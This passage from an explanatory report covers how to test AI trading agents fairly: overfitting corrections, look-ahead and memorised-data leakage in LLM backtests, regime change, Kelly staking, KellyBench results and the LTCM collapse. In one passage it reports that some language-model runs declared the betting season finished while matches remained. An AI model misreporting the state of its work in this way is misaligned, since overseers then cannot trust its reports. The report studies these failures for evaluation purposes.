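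A hundred versions of one agent with slightly different settings make similar trades, so they count as fewer than a hundred independent attempts. But developers often forget to count some of their choices. Every random seed, reward formula, prompt, list of shares and start date they compared on the test data is an attempt. The training algorithm also searches through a huge number of policies, so a profit on the training data is not evidence of skill.

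Look-ahead leakage can happen by accident. For example, a developer might divide each price by its average over the whole ten years, so the agent can tell in year one whether prices will later be higher. Company accounts are another source, because databases often replace the original figures with corrected ones. Choosing to test on Tesla and Amazon also leaks information, since the developer already knows they did well.

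Leaving failed companies out of the data has a similar effect, called *survivorship bias*. Suppose one of 100 companies goes bankrupt during the year and the other 99 gain 8%. A database of today's companies shows an average gain of 8%, but an investor who put equal amounts into all 100 made 6.9%. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the bias inflates returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. It can be much larger for an agent that buys shares after a fall, because the database leaves out the shares that never recovered. Only 48 of the 80 trading-agent studies that Xia and colleagues examined report controlling for this bias.

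Finally, a backtest may fill orders that the market would not have filled. A common mistake is to calculate a signal from the closing price and then buy at that price, after trading has ended. Another is to assume that an order to buy at \$100 is filled whenever the price touches \$100, although other buyers may have been ahead in the queue. Orders at the back of the queue also tend to get worse fills, because they are most likely to fill when the price is about to fall further.

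### Correcting for the number of attempts

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, ask whether a result is better than the best that luck would have produced. The calculation starts with the number of independent attempts $N$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their Sharpe ratios. If none of the attempts had any skill, the expected best would be about

$$S_0=\sigma\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right].$$

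Here $\gamma$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability $p$. The next step compares $S_0$ with the Sharpe ratio $S$ of the chosen strategy, measured over $T$ returns:

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-aS+\frac{k-1}{4}S^2}}\right).$$

The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The skewness $a$ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $k$ is above 3 if extreme returns are unusually frequent. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both reduce the score of a profitable strategy. $S$, $S_0$ and $\sigma$ must be in the same units as the returns, so an annual Sharpe ratio has to be divided by $\sqrt{252}$ when the returns are daily.

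Suppose a developer tries 100 independent agents on five years of daily data. Their annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best is 1.5. If none of the agents had any skill, the best would still be expected to score 1.13 by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.79, which means that an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.13 would score below 1.5 about 79% of the time. A common pass mark is 0.95, so the agent fails. If the developer had tried only ten agents, or hid the other 90 attempts, the expected best would be 0.70 and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.96, so the agent would pass.

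In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) test a developer's method of choosing a strategy. They divide the history into blocks, use half of the blocks to pick the best strategy, and check how it ranks against the others in the remaining blocks. They repeat this for every possible split. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median in the blocks not used to pick it.

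For example, four agents might have these returns over four quarters:

| Agent | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 6% | −4% | −3% |
| B | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| C | −3% | −4% | 8% | 6% |
| D | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four. Agent A has the highest total in quarters 1 and 2 but comes last in quarters 3 and 4. Agent C wins quarters 3 and 4 but comes last in quarters 1 and 2. Agent A also wins quarters 1 and 4 but comes third in quarters 2 and 3. Agent B wins the remaining three splits and comes first or second in the other half each time. The winner comes third or last in the other half in three of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 50%, and picking the agent that did best in half the year was no better than picking at random. In practice, researchers rank by Sharpe ratio and use more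 blocks; sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits.

Neither method detects look-ahead leakage. An agent with access to future data performs well in both halves of the data, so its estimated probability of overfitting is close to zero, and its Sharpe ratio may stay high even after deflation. A developer therefore has to rule out leakage before using either method.

### What happened after the backtests

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and tested trading programs. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 of these programs using at least six months of data from after they were finished. Differences in the backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and drawdown in the backtest were better predictors. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for programs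 whose writers had run more backtests, as the theory of selection predicts.

The later results were also simulated, so the study leaves out the difficulties of live trading. They covered short periods too. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, which would hide much of the relationship between backtests and later results even if the backtests had measured skill accurately. The backtests did contain some useful information, because a machine-learning model that combined many features of each one explained 17% of the differences in later results among programs it had not seen.

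The evidence on commercial products covers longer periods. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared the backtested and live performance of 215 rule-based strategies sold by investment banks. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median Sharpe ratio as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median decline was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio.

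The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years, so the financial crisis of 2008 might have distorted the comparison. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (Mathematical Investor, 2017) reports that the median decline was still 62% when comparing only the three years before launch with the three years after. The most complex strategies declined by about 30 percentage points more than the simplest. This suggests overfitting, because a strategy with more rules and settings can fit the past in more ways, but there could be other causes, such as competitors copying a strategy until it stops working.

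The sample may make the banks' strategies look better than they were, since the researchers selected 215 from a database of about 3,000. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that banks have retired two in five such products, and that the retired ones had tended to decline more after launch. A later study by Suhonen and Lennkh included discontinued products. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* reports that the study found a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 349 strategies from 2008 to 2017, with a return of 0.80% a year above the risk-free rate. Many weak strategies can therefore produce a respectable Sharpe ratio when combined, but this return is before costs, and a 1% fee would eliminate it.

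*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that many backtests reflect good conditions more than skill. Liu, who works for an asset manager, studied 1,726 strategies from ten institutions and scaled their returns to a volatility of 10%. The average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. A strategy with a backtested return one percentage point higher than another's earned only 0.14 points more after launch, and only 0.03 points more when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies.

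Timing helps to explain this. Strategies launched after a poor year for their type improved by about 0.8 percentage points on average, while those launched after the best years declined by about 3.5 to 4.5. Liu uses this pattern to predict live returns by multiplying the backtested return by 0.137, then subtracting 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the type's recent return exceeds its long-run average. By this rule, a strategy that made 12% in its backtest should be expected to lose 5.9% if its type's recent return is 1.5 standard deviations above average.

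The deduction of 5 points looks too large. In a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart. Liu's top and bottom fifths differed by about 5 points, which suggests a deduction closer to 2 points per standard deviation and an expected loss of about 1.4%. With either deduction, the buyer should check how similar strategies did over the backtest period before crediting the agent for its return.

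### Language models may remember the test period

A developer can withhold later prices and news from a language model during a backtest, but the model's training data may already include them. A model trained on text up to October 2023 may have been trained on reports that a share soared early that year. In a backtest on 2023, it can use those reports to buy the share before it rises.

An agent can do well in a backtest by remembering only a little of the test period. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% each day with equal probability, and an agent with no skill remembers the direction on one day in twenty and guesses on the others. It is right 52.5% of the time and earns about 12.6% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

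*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models remember with 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Some asked for a share's closing price on a given day, with full marks for an answer within 1%. Average scores for the three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3, ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares reacted to events. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-5 could correctly describe, without searching the web, how Apple's shares had moved in 2021.

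To test whether this memory affects trading, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published agents using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' results in the second and third quarters of 2021 with those in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

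This is consistent with leakage, but two periods with similar market returns can differ in many other ways. The five agents traded the same shares in the same months, so their declines are not five independent results. A more convincing test would run two models with different training cutoffs over the same dates, chosen so that only one model's training data could cover them.

In another test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs by deleting important news, replacing prices with random ones or changing technical indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the agents were reciting what they remembered. But an agent that always recommends buying would also give the same answer, without remembering anything. Running this test on dates after the cutoff as well would have separated the two explanations.

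In the most direct experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues introduced the leak deliberately. They trained two small models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its pre-training level. A backtest on the first half of 2022 would therefore have ranked the trained versions higher, although they had become worse at predicting unseen data.

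The paper also proposes a remedy called FactFin, in which the language model writes a trading program instead of making each decision itself. FactFin then alters the data and prefers programs that respond to the change. This makes it harder for the model to use remembered prices, but a model that remembers which shares rose could still write a program that suits those shares.

Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the profits in this literature. In the same study, three systems of cooperating agents beat buying and holding on all six assets between July 2024 and June 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff. On Nvidia shares, they made between 44% and 59%, compared with 28% from buying and holding. These results come from one year and six well-known assets, five of which rose. The researchers had the whole year's data before they published, so they could have favoured assets on which the agents did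 well, even unintentionally.

Li, Kim and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER to test such results on more shares and over longer periods. Developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for FinMem, a language-model agent, trading Tesla over the six months to April 2023. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, they got 0.93 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.40 with another. For Microsoft, the reported ratio was 1.44, and the repeat tests gave −0.55 and 0.79. Six months is so short that even the original 2.68 is less than two standard errors from zero. TradingAgents, one of the systems in *Profit Mirage*, was first tested by its developers on three shares for three months.

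FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 shares, including those of companies that later left the market. One test used shares drawn at random from the index's historical membership. Buying and holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for the agent FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With shares chosen because they had recently risen, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03.

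These agents did badly even though their language models had probably been trained on text about most of the period. If memorization were as profitable as *Profit Mirage* suggests, they should have done well. One possible explanation is that models memorize far more about famous shares in recent years than about ordinary shares in 2006. Leakage may therefore inflate some backtests and not others, and a developer can't correct for it by deducting a fixed percentage.

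Chen and colleagues' StockBench avoids the problem by using recent data. Thirteen models each started with \$100,000 and traded 20 large US shares from 3 March to 30 June 2025 (82 trading days). Each model received prices, company figures and news once a day, and the researchers averaged three runs. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them returned 0.4%, with a maximum drawdown of 15.2%.

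Eight of the 13 models had higher returns than this benchmark, the best of them 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns, although according to the paper's summary most models struggled to beat it. But these differences are small compared with the random variation between runs. Kimi-K2 returned 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across runs on the same dates. The ranking also changed with the period. GPT-OSS-120B was last in a falling market from January to April and first in a rising one from May to August.

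StockBench charges no trading costs. With a spread of 4 basis points, an agent that replaced its whole portfolio every day would have paid about 3.3% over the 82 days, more than any model earned. An agent that replaced a tenth of its portfolio each day would have paid 0.3%.

The test period also goes out of date as developers release new models, because leakage is a risk for any model trained on text about that period. The training data for a 2026 model may well include text about the spring of 2025, so StockBench needs new data for each generation of models, which Chen and colleagues plan to add. The models tested in StockBench and the other studies have since been replaced, so their profits and losses are a poor guide to what current models can do.

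### A clean test, in order

The developer should first freeze the agent by fixing its model version, prompts, tools, share list and position limits before the test begins. A company that hosts a language model may update it during the test, so the developer needs a version that will not change. If the test uses past dates, the agent must not have an ordinary web search tool, because it could look up what happened.

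The log of attempts should begin with the first experiment and include the abandoned ones. For each attempt, it should record the settings, the dates and the full series of returns so that a reviewer can calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of overfitting. If the developer changes the agent after seeing the test result, the test period has become training data and the changed agent needs a new test period.

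The test data should start after the latest training cutoff of any model in the system, including one that only summarises the news. A gap of a few months is safer, because developers sometimes add newer text in later rounds of training. The list of shares should date from before the test period, and shares that disappear during the test should stay in the results. An agent that uses no language model needs the same separation between the data used to build it and the data used to test it.

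Costs should include spreads, fees, slippage, market impact, interest on borrowed money and the expense of running the agent. A language model that costs \$5 per trading day uses up \$1,260 a year, or 5% of a \$25,000 account.

The last step is to compare the result with a simple benchmark that takes similar risks. Suppose the agent makes 12% while the market makes 10% and the risk-free rate is 4%. If the agent's holdings tend to move 1.5 times as much as the market, an investor could have earned 13% by borrowing to buy an index fund. The agent beat the market but fell one percentage point short of this benchmark.

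Such a test takes a long time to confirm real skill. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years, on average, to reach the usual 5% significance level, and one with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs almost 11. Over the 82 days of StockBench, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1.75. The data after a new model's cutoff often cover only a few months, so testers must choose between a long period that the model may have seen in training and a short one dominated by luck. Keeping an older model helps, because the period after its cutoff gets longer every day. Live contests also prevent leakage, but they are usually short too.

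A clean backtest is better at rejecting bad agents than at approving good ones. The teaching notes *Backtesting and Validation* call backtests "a filter, not an oracle". An agent that loses to an index fund after costs needs a good explanation before anyone gives it money. An agent that passes has traded well in the test period, which may not have included a crash or a change in interest rates. Agents on the betting benchmark KellyBench did well in backtests but failed later. Even ten years of clean data would not show what happens when an agent trades large amounts or when other traders learn to predict it.

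## Testing the agent when market conditions change

An agent that passes a clean backtest may still fail after a regime change, a lasting shift in how the market behaves. A developer has to tell such a shift apart from bad luck or a brief shock.

Suppose an agent has been winning 55% of its even-money bets and then wins only 100 of the next 200. This may be bad luck, since an agent with a true win rate of 55% wins 100 or fewer about 9% of the time. In that case, its prospects are unchanged. A one-day shock, such as a surprise election result, may instead have cost it ten bets at once before the old pattern returned. Or the regime may have changed, with the true win rate falling to 50% and staying there. The totals are the same in all three cases, but the agent should keep betting after bad luck and stop after a regime change. It can survive a shock only if its bets were already small.

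### Why agents recognise a shift late

Economists often represent regimes with a *Markov-switching model*, which James Hamilton used in 1989 to describe recessions and expansions in the United States. In the two-state version, each state has its own probabilities, and the market has a fixed chance of switching states at every step. Traders can't observe the state, so they have to infer it from prices or their own results.

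Take an agent that buys shares after a dip. In the rebound state 60% of its trades make money, and in the slide state only 40% do. The chance of a switch is 1% per trade, so each state lasts 100 trades on average. Let $b$ be the probability that the agent gives to the rebound state before a trade. After a loss, Bayes' rule changes it to

$$b'=\frac{0.4\,b}{0.4\,b+0.6\,(1-b)}.$$

The agent then allows for a possible switch before the next trade, which gives $0.99\,b'+0.01\,(1-b')$.

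If the agent starts with a probability of 90%, one loss lowers it to 86%, and allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 85%. It takes six straight losses to bring the probability below 50%, and a slide seldom produces that many because 40% of the trades still make money. At the more typical rate of three losses to every two wins, the probability first drops below 50% on about the 19th trade, after 12 losses and 7 wins.

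The agent could stop trading sooner, for instance when the probability drops below 70%, which would take four losses in a row. But even in the rebound state, any four consecutive trades have a 2.6% chance of all losing, so the agent would quite often stop for no good reason.

A rise in volatility is easier to detect than a fall in the win rate. Suppose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1% in a calm state and 3% in a turbulent one, and the agent assigns turbulence a probability of 2%. One 3% price drop raises that probability to about 27%, and a second raises it to about 87%. If the next day is quiet instead, the probability falls back to 11%, as it should after a one-day shock.

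These are *filtered* probabilities, which use only the data available at the time. *Smoothed* probabilities use the whole sample, including later data, so a backtest that gives them to the agent has look-ahead leakage. Charts of smoothed probabilities also make shifts look much easier to spot than they were at the time. Alvarez, Camacho and Ruiz describe both kinds and note that analysts usually date past turning points by when the probability of a regime crosses a chosen threshold.

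The estimated states can also be unreliable. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, applied Hamilton's exact model to revised figures for US output. The results resembled Hamilton's only when the estimation used the same years of data, 1952 to 1984, and particular starting values. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither divided history into recessions and expansions. A developer who uses such a model should re-estimate it from several starting values and over several samples. The model also has only the states the developer gave it, so it will assign any new kind of market to one of those states.

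### Staking on an edge that has gone

How much a late response costs depends on how much the agent bets. The usual starting point is the Kelly stake, the fraction of wealth that maximises long-run growth if the agent's probabilities are right. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give it for a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $r$ for each unit staked:

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}.$$

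At even money $r$ is 1, so an agent that believes it wins 55% of the time stakes 10% of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction $f$ on each of $n$ bets and its true win rate is $p$, its typical wealth at the end, as a multiple of what it had at the start, is

$$\exp\big(n\,[\,p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)\,]\big).$$

For 200 bets this gives:

| Stake | True win rate 55% | 52.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly) | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
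| 5% (half) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| 2.5% (quarter) | 1.55 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

If an agent stakes the full 10%, its money stops growing when its win rate falls to 52.5%, although it still wins more often than it loses. At 50% the bets are fair, so the average across many such agents stays at 1.0 times their starting money. But a few very lucky agents keep the average that high, and the typical agent loses 63% of its money.

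The agent also learns from its bets that its edge has gone, but at full Kelly stakes this is very expensive. A win multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.1. It also multiplies the odds that the true win rate is 55% rather than 50% by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. A loss multiplies both by 0.9. An agent that started out considering the two rates equally likely must therefore lose 95% of its money to become 95% confident that it has no edge, which typically takes about 590 bets. At a quarter of the stake, the agent typically loses 17% of its money to get the same evidence.

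An agent that starts out confident does worse. If it was 90% sure of its edge at the start, it is still 77% sure after losing 63% of its wealth over 200 bets.

### A season of football bets

Grady and colleagues built KellyBench to test language models on this kind of problem. Each model bets on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, for 120 matchdays. It receives match results from 1993 onwards, bookmakers' odds from 2002 and player statistics from 2008, and it can write and run its own forecasting programs. On each matchday it sees the final odds before kick-off, places bets, and then receives the results and new statistics. The reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth, which full Kelly staking maximises on average if the probabilities are right.

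Football changes from season to season, as markets do. Teams buy players, and each year three teams from the division below replace the three worst. Home advantage shrank in 2020 when the pandemic kept crowds out of stadiums, so models fitted to earlier seasons overrated home teams.

All five models lost money on average over five runs each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
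|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model with no edge over the bookmaker could have kept nearly all its money by betting a penny each matchday. In one run, GPT-5.4 did this on 60% of matchdays, after finding that its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the bookmaker's.

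In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling promoted teams. Luton Town had no Premier League matches in the data, and Burnley and Sheffield United had returned with different squads. In one GLM-5 run, the agent identified missing data as the source of its apparent edge on Luton on the first day. It stopped betting on Luton's matches but kept betting on those involving the other two teams.

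The opening match shows how a bad probability estimate can lead to a large bet. Burnley were at home to the champions, Manchester City, and the odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win. A program written by Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40.1%. At those odds, the Kelly stake is 32% of the bettor's money. The program staked a quarter of that on Burnley, £17 of its £220, plus £11 on two other outcomes, and lost all three bets. Cautious staking kept the loss to 13% of its money. Claude later rebuilt the program to combine its own forecasts with the bookmaker's odds, and the balance recovered from a low of £135 to finish at £219.

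Runs that kept adapting lost less on average. Grady and colleagues report an average return of −11.1% for runs they classed as fully adaptive, −49.6% for partly adaptive runs and −70.0% for static runs. They write that most runs never updated their statistical models after the season started, although in their own count of failures they list this problem for only 7 of 25 runs.

These averages can't show how much of the difference came from retraining, because the stronger models also adapted more. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the only one with daily retraining gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But the retrained run also limited its stakes more strictly than most of the others. The most profitable Claude run made no changes during the season, and a GPT-5.4 run that switched repeatedly between four betting rules based on their recent results lost 32.9%.

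Many losses had little to do with changing conditions. In seven runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets. In eight, it declared the season finished while matches remained. Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its money on a single match because of a garbled command. For the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were on average less accurate than the bookmaker's, so the models may never have had an edge. A developer who sees an agent lose money should rule out these simpler causes before blaming a change in market conditions.

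Human results suggest that the task was hard but not hopeless. A person with two years' experience of football models, who had a week for the task, made 5.1% on 39 bets. That person's probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. A deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%, but still did better than three of the five language models.

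KellyBench covers one past season, and all 25 runs bet on the same matches, so the runs are far from independent. The bookmaker's margin was about 5.3%, so on an event with a true probability of one half, a bettor has to win about 52.7% of the time to break even. A model can bet any amount without moving the odds, which makes the test easier than a real market. All the models had training data from after the season ended, and one wrote that it remembered the score of the opening match. Grady and colleagues instructed the models to follow rules and saw no sign that they exploited such memories. Training on later data would normally have raised the returns, so it doesn't explain the losses.

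The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better. In June 2026, Princeton University released CEO-Bench, in which a model starts with \$1 million and runs a simulated start-up for 500 days as conditions change. Most models went bankrupt, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Claude Fable 5 survived both its runs and finished the better one with \$47 million. It had to use sales, cancellations and complaints to infer what customers wanted, so the result is evidence that newer models can adapt over a long period. However, the simulated customers follow rules that the designers wrote. An agent that profits by learning those rules may still be unable to beat other traders, whose knowledge is already reflected in market prices.

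### Long-Term Capital Management

In 1998 a shift in market behaviour almost bankrupted Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a fund whose partners included the highly respected economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. LTCM typically bought one asset, borrowed and sold a similar but more expensive one, and waited for the two prices to converge. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on fixed portions of the same group's income, but Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that split justified. LTCM bet that the premium would shrink.

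*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that the fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997, it gave \$2.7 billion back to investors but kept its positions about as large. This left \$4.8 billion of capital supporting some \$125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of more than 25 to 1.

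Russia defaulted on its rouble debt on 17 August 1998, and investors around the world rushed into safer and more easily traded assets. LTCM lost \$1.8 billion that month, about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of its remaining capital. After further losses, 14 firms agreed on 23 September to put in \$3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

Donald MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* uses interviews with LTCM's partners and rivals to reconstruct the assumptions in its risk model. In five years of data, the correlations between the fund's positions were typically 0.1 or less. The partners assumed correlations of about 0.3 as a safety margin. In the crisis, the actual correlations rose to about 0.7, so positions in unrelated markets lost money together.

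Suppose a portfolio holds ten equal positions, and the monthly profit on each has a standard deviation of \$100. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio's monthly profit rises from \$436 when the correlation between positions is 0.1 to \$608 at 0.3 and \$854 at 0.7. The partners' safety margin covered less than half of the increase.

But correlations alone can't account for the loss. LTCM's model put the volatility of its capital at 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month, so the August loss was more than ten standard deviations. With correlations of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the loss would still have been more than seven standard deviations. The volatility estimate may date from before the fund returned money to investors, which raised its leverage, but individual positions must also have moved much further than the model predicted.

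The President's Working Group on Financial Markets explains this as a regime change. Traders had estimated their risk models on data from calmer years, so the models understated both the size of the losses and the chance that they would happen at the same time. A longer history might have helped, but the partners knew about earlier crises and had tested the portfolio against events such as a stock-market crash and an Italian default. They did not expect other traders to keep selling as price gaps widened, when the gaps should have attracted buyers.

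MacKenzie attributes that selling to imitation. Other banks and funds had copied LTCM's trades, so when some of them sold to limit their losses, they pushed prices against everyone else with the same positions. The selling began in July, before the Russian default, when the bank Salomon Brothers closed its US arbitrage desk. If MacKenzie is right, the correlations rose because the same kinds of traders owned the positions, and past prices would have given little warning.

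To separate imitation from the general rush to safety, MacKenzie compared similar assets that LTCM and its imitators had traded differently. One comparison used the swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap and the yield on a government bond. A rush to safety should widen it in every country. Between early summer and September it widened by 23 basis points in the United States and 40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet on it narrowing. It widened by 6 in France, where LTCM had bet on it widening, and by 7 in Japan, where LTCM's bets cancelled out.

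The attacks of 11 September 2001 also led investors to move into safer assets, but LTCM's successor fund avoided a large loss, with returns close to zero that month. Traders MacKenzie interviewed estimated that perhaps a tenth as much money was invested in such strategies then as in 1998.

This is good evidence that imitation made the losses worse, but weaker evidence that it was the main cause, because only a few countries and positions can be compared this way, and countries differ in other ways. Much of the price data also came from the successor fund, whose managers stood to benefit from an explanation that did not blame their risk-taking. MacKenzie points out that LTCM's leverage was about the same as the average for the five largest investment banks. But the President's Working Group on Financial Markets judged that the fund's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times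 that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, a reply to MacKenzie, Hardie argues that much of what people call arbitrage resembles ordinary investing. If so, trading agents that don't do arbitrage are also at risk from crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions.

The episode also shows that a temporary shock can ruin a heavily leveraged fund, just as a permanent regime change can. The Royal Dutch premium rose above 17% during the crisis and disappeared in 2001, as LTCM had bet it would. A trader with no borrowed money could have waited. But if a fund has positions worth ten times its capital, a rise in the premium from 8% to 17% costs it about 90% of that capital.

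### Holding out periods and stressing the portfolio

A developer can test for these weaknesses by keeping whole periods out of the training data. One version of the agent might train without 2008 and then trade through 2008, and another might do the same for 2022, when interest rates rose. The training data should also leave out some weeks on either side of the test period. Removing random days doesn't work, because the days next to them contain nearly the same information.

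Training on years after the test period is a form of look-ahead leakage, so these tests can't estimate what the agent would have earned, but they can show how it behaves in conditions it wasn't trained on. If the agent uses a language model that someone else trained, the developer can't remove 2008 from that model's training data, so the method works only on the parts the developer trains.

A test report should list the results for each period separately. An agent that makes 20% in each of four periods and loses 60% in the fifth has an average return of 4%, but a dollar invested throughout becomes 83 cents. There are few crises to hold out for testing, so good results in three of them don't establish that the agent will survive the next.

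KellyBench suggests an easier test for gaps in the data. The developer deletes the history of a few shares and checks how much the agent then bets on them. If the agent bets more on a share because it has less data on it, it has the same fault as the models that bet on Burnley.

The next step is to raise volatility and correlations together, since LTCM suffered from both. For the ten positions above, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 and doubling the volatility increases the portfolio's standard deviation from \$608 to \$1,709. If the agent has \$5,000 of capital, a loss of two standard deviations would then take 68% of it, up from 24%. The correlations should be between the profits on the positions, because a rise in the correlation between two share prices can reduce the risk of a trade that buys one and sells the other. The test should also make selling more expensive, because LTCM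 could not reduce its positions quickly without adding to its losses.

These stresses have the advantage of not depending on whether regime change or imitation explains what happened in 1998, but someone has to choose how large to make them. The partners at LTCM tripled the correlations they had observed, but the increase was too small.

### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining helps an agent drop a pattern that has stopped working, but it also makes the agent react to chance. For example, suppose an agent estimates its win rate from its last $n$ even-money bets and stakes the full Kelly fraction on whichever side looks better. If its true edge (win rate minus loss rate) is $E$, staking a fraction $f$ of its capital gives a growth rate of about $Ef-f^2/2$ per bet. Growth is highest when $f=E$, and random error in the estimate lowers it by about $1/(2n)$ per bet on average. With a win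 rate of 55%, $E$ is 0.10 and the highest possible growth rate is about 0.005 per bet.

If the win rate then falls to 50%, the agent must make $n$ more bets before the old ones drop out of its estimate. Until then, it keeps staking on an edge that no longer exists, though it stakes less each time. The last column of the table includes only the cost of this delay, not the continuing cost of random error.

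| Bets in the estimate | Growth lost to chance while the edge lasts | Wealth lost to delay after the edge goes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All of it | 15% |
| 400 | 25% | 49% |
| 1,600 | 6% | 93% |

No choice of $n$, the number of bets the agent uses, keeps the losses from chance and delay both small. The best choice depends on how often the market changes, which the agent doesn't know. Smaller stakes reduce both losses, but the agent then grows more slowly while the edge lasts. At a quarter of the Kelly fraction, an agent that uses 400 bets loses about 4% of its growth to chance and about 4% of its wealth to delay.

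More complicated agents have more ways to mistake random variation for a change in the market. The football modeller in KellyBench designed about 260 statistical features and kept fewer than ten. Several features had worked for a few seasons and then failed in the final backtest. An agent that retrains every week without a similarly strict test may repeatedly adopt features like these and drop them after they lose money.

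A developer can measure the trade-off by creating a shift on a known date, for example by shuffling the returns after that date so that the agent's signals no longer predict them. The developer then records how much the agent loses before it halves its stakes. Running the same agent on the unshuffled data shows how often it halves its stakes when nothing has changed. The developer should also compare a few retraining schedules chosen in advance, such as never, quarterly and weekly, with the same trading costs for each. Each schedule counts as another attempt in the log.

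## Testing what happens when the market reacts to the agent

An agent can cause the market changes that make it fail. Its orders move prices, other traders copy its strategy or compete for the same profits, and agents with similar positions may all try to sell at once. A backtest on recorded prices leaves out the agent's effect on the market.

The investor George Soros called this kind of feedback *reflexivity* in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). One of his examples is the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Investors paid high prices for companies whose earnings per share were growing fast. The companies used their expensive shares to buy other businesses, which raised earnings per share again and seemed to prove the investors right.

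The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had measured how people behaved under past policies and used the results to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, if a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the old relationship between inflation and unemployment no longer holds. Adding a trading agent to a market has a similar effect, because other traders' past behaviour was a response to a market without the agent.

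Neither argument gives the size of the effect. For the agent's own orders, researchers have measured it quite well.

### How much an order moves the price

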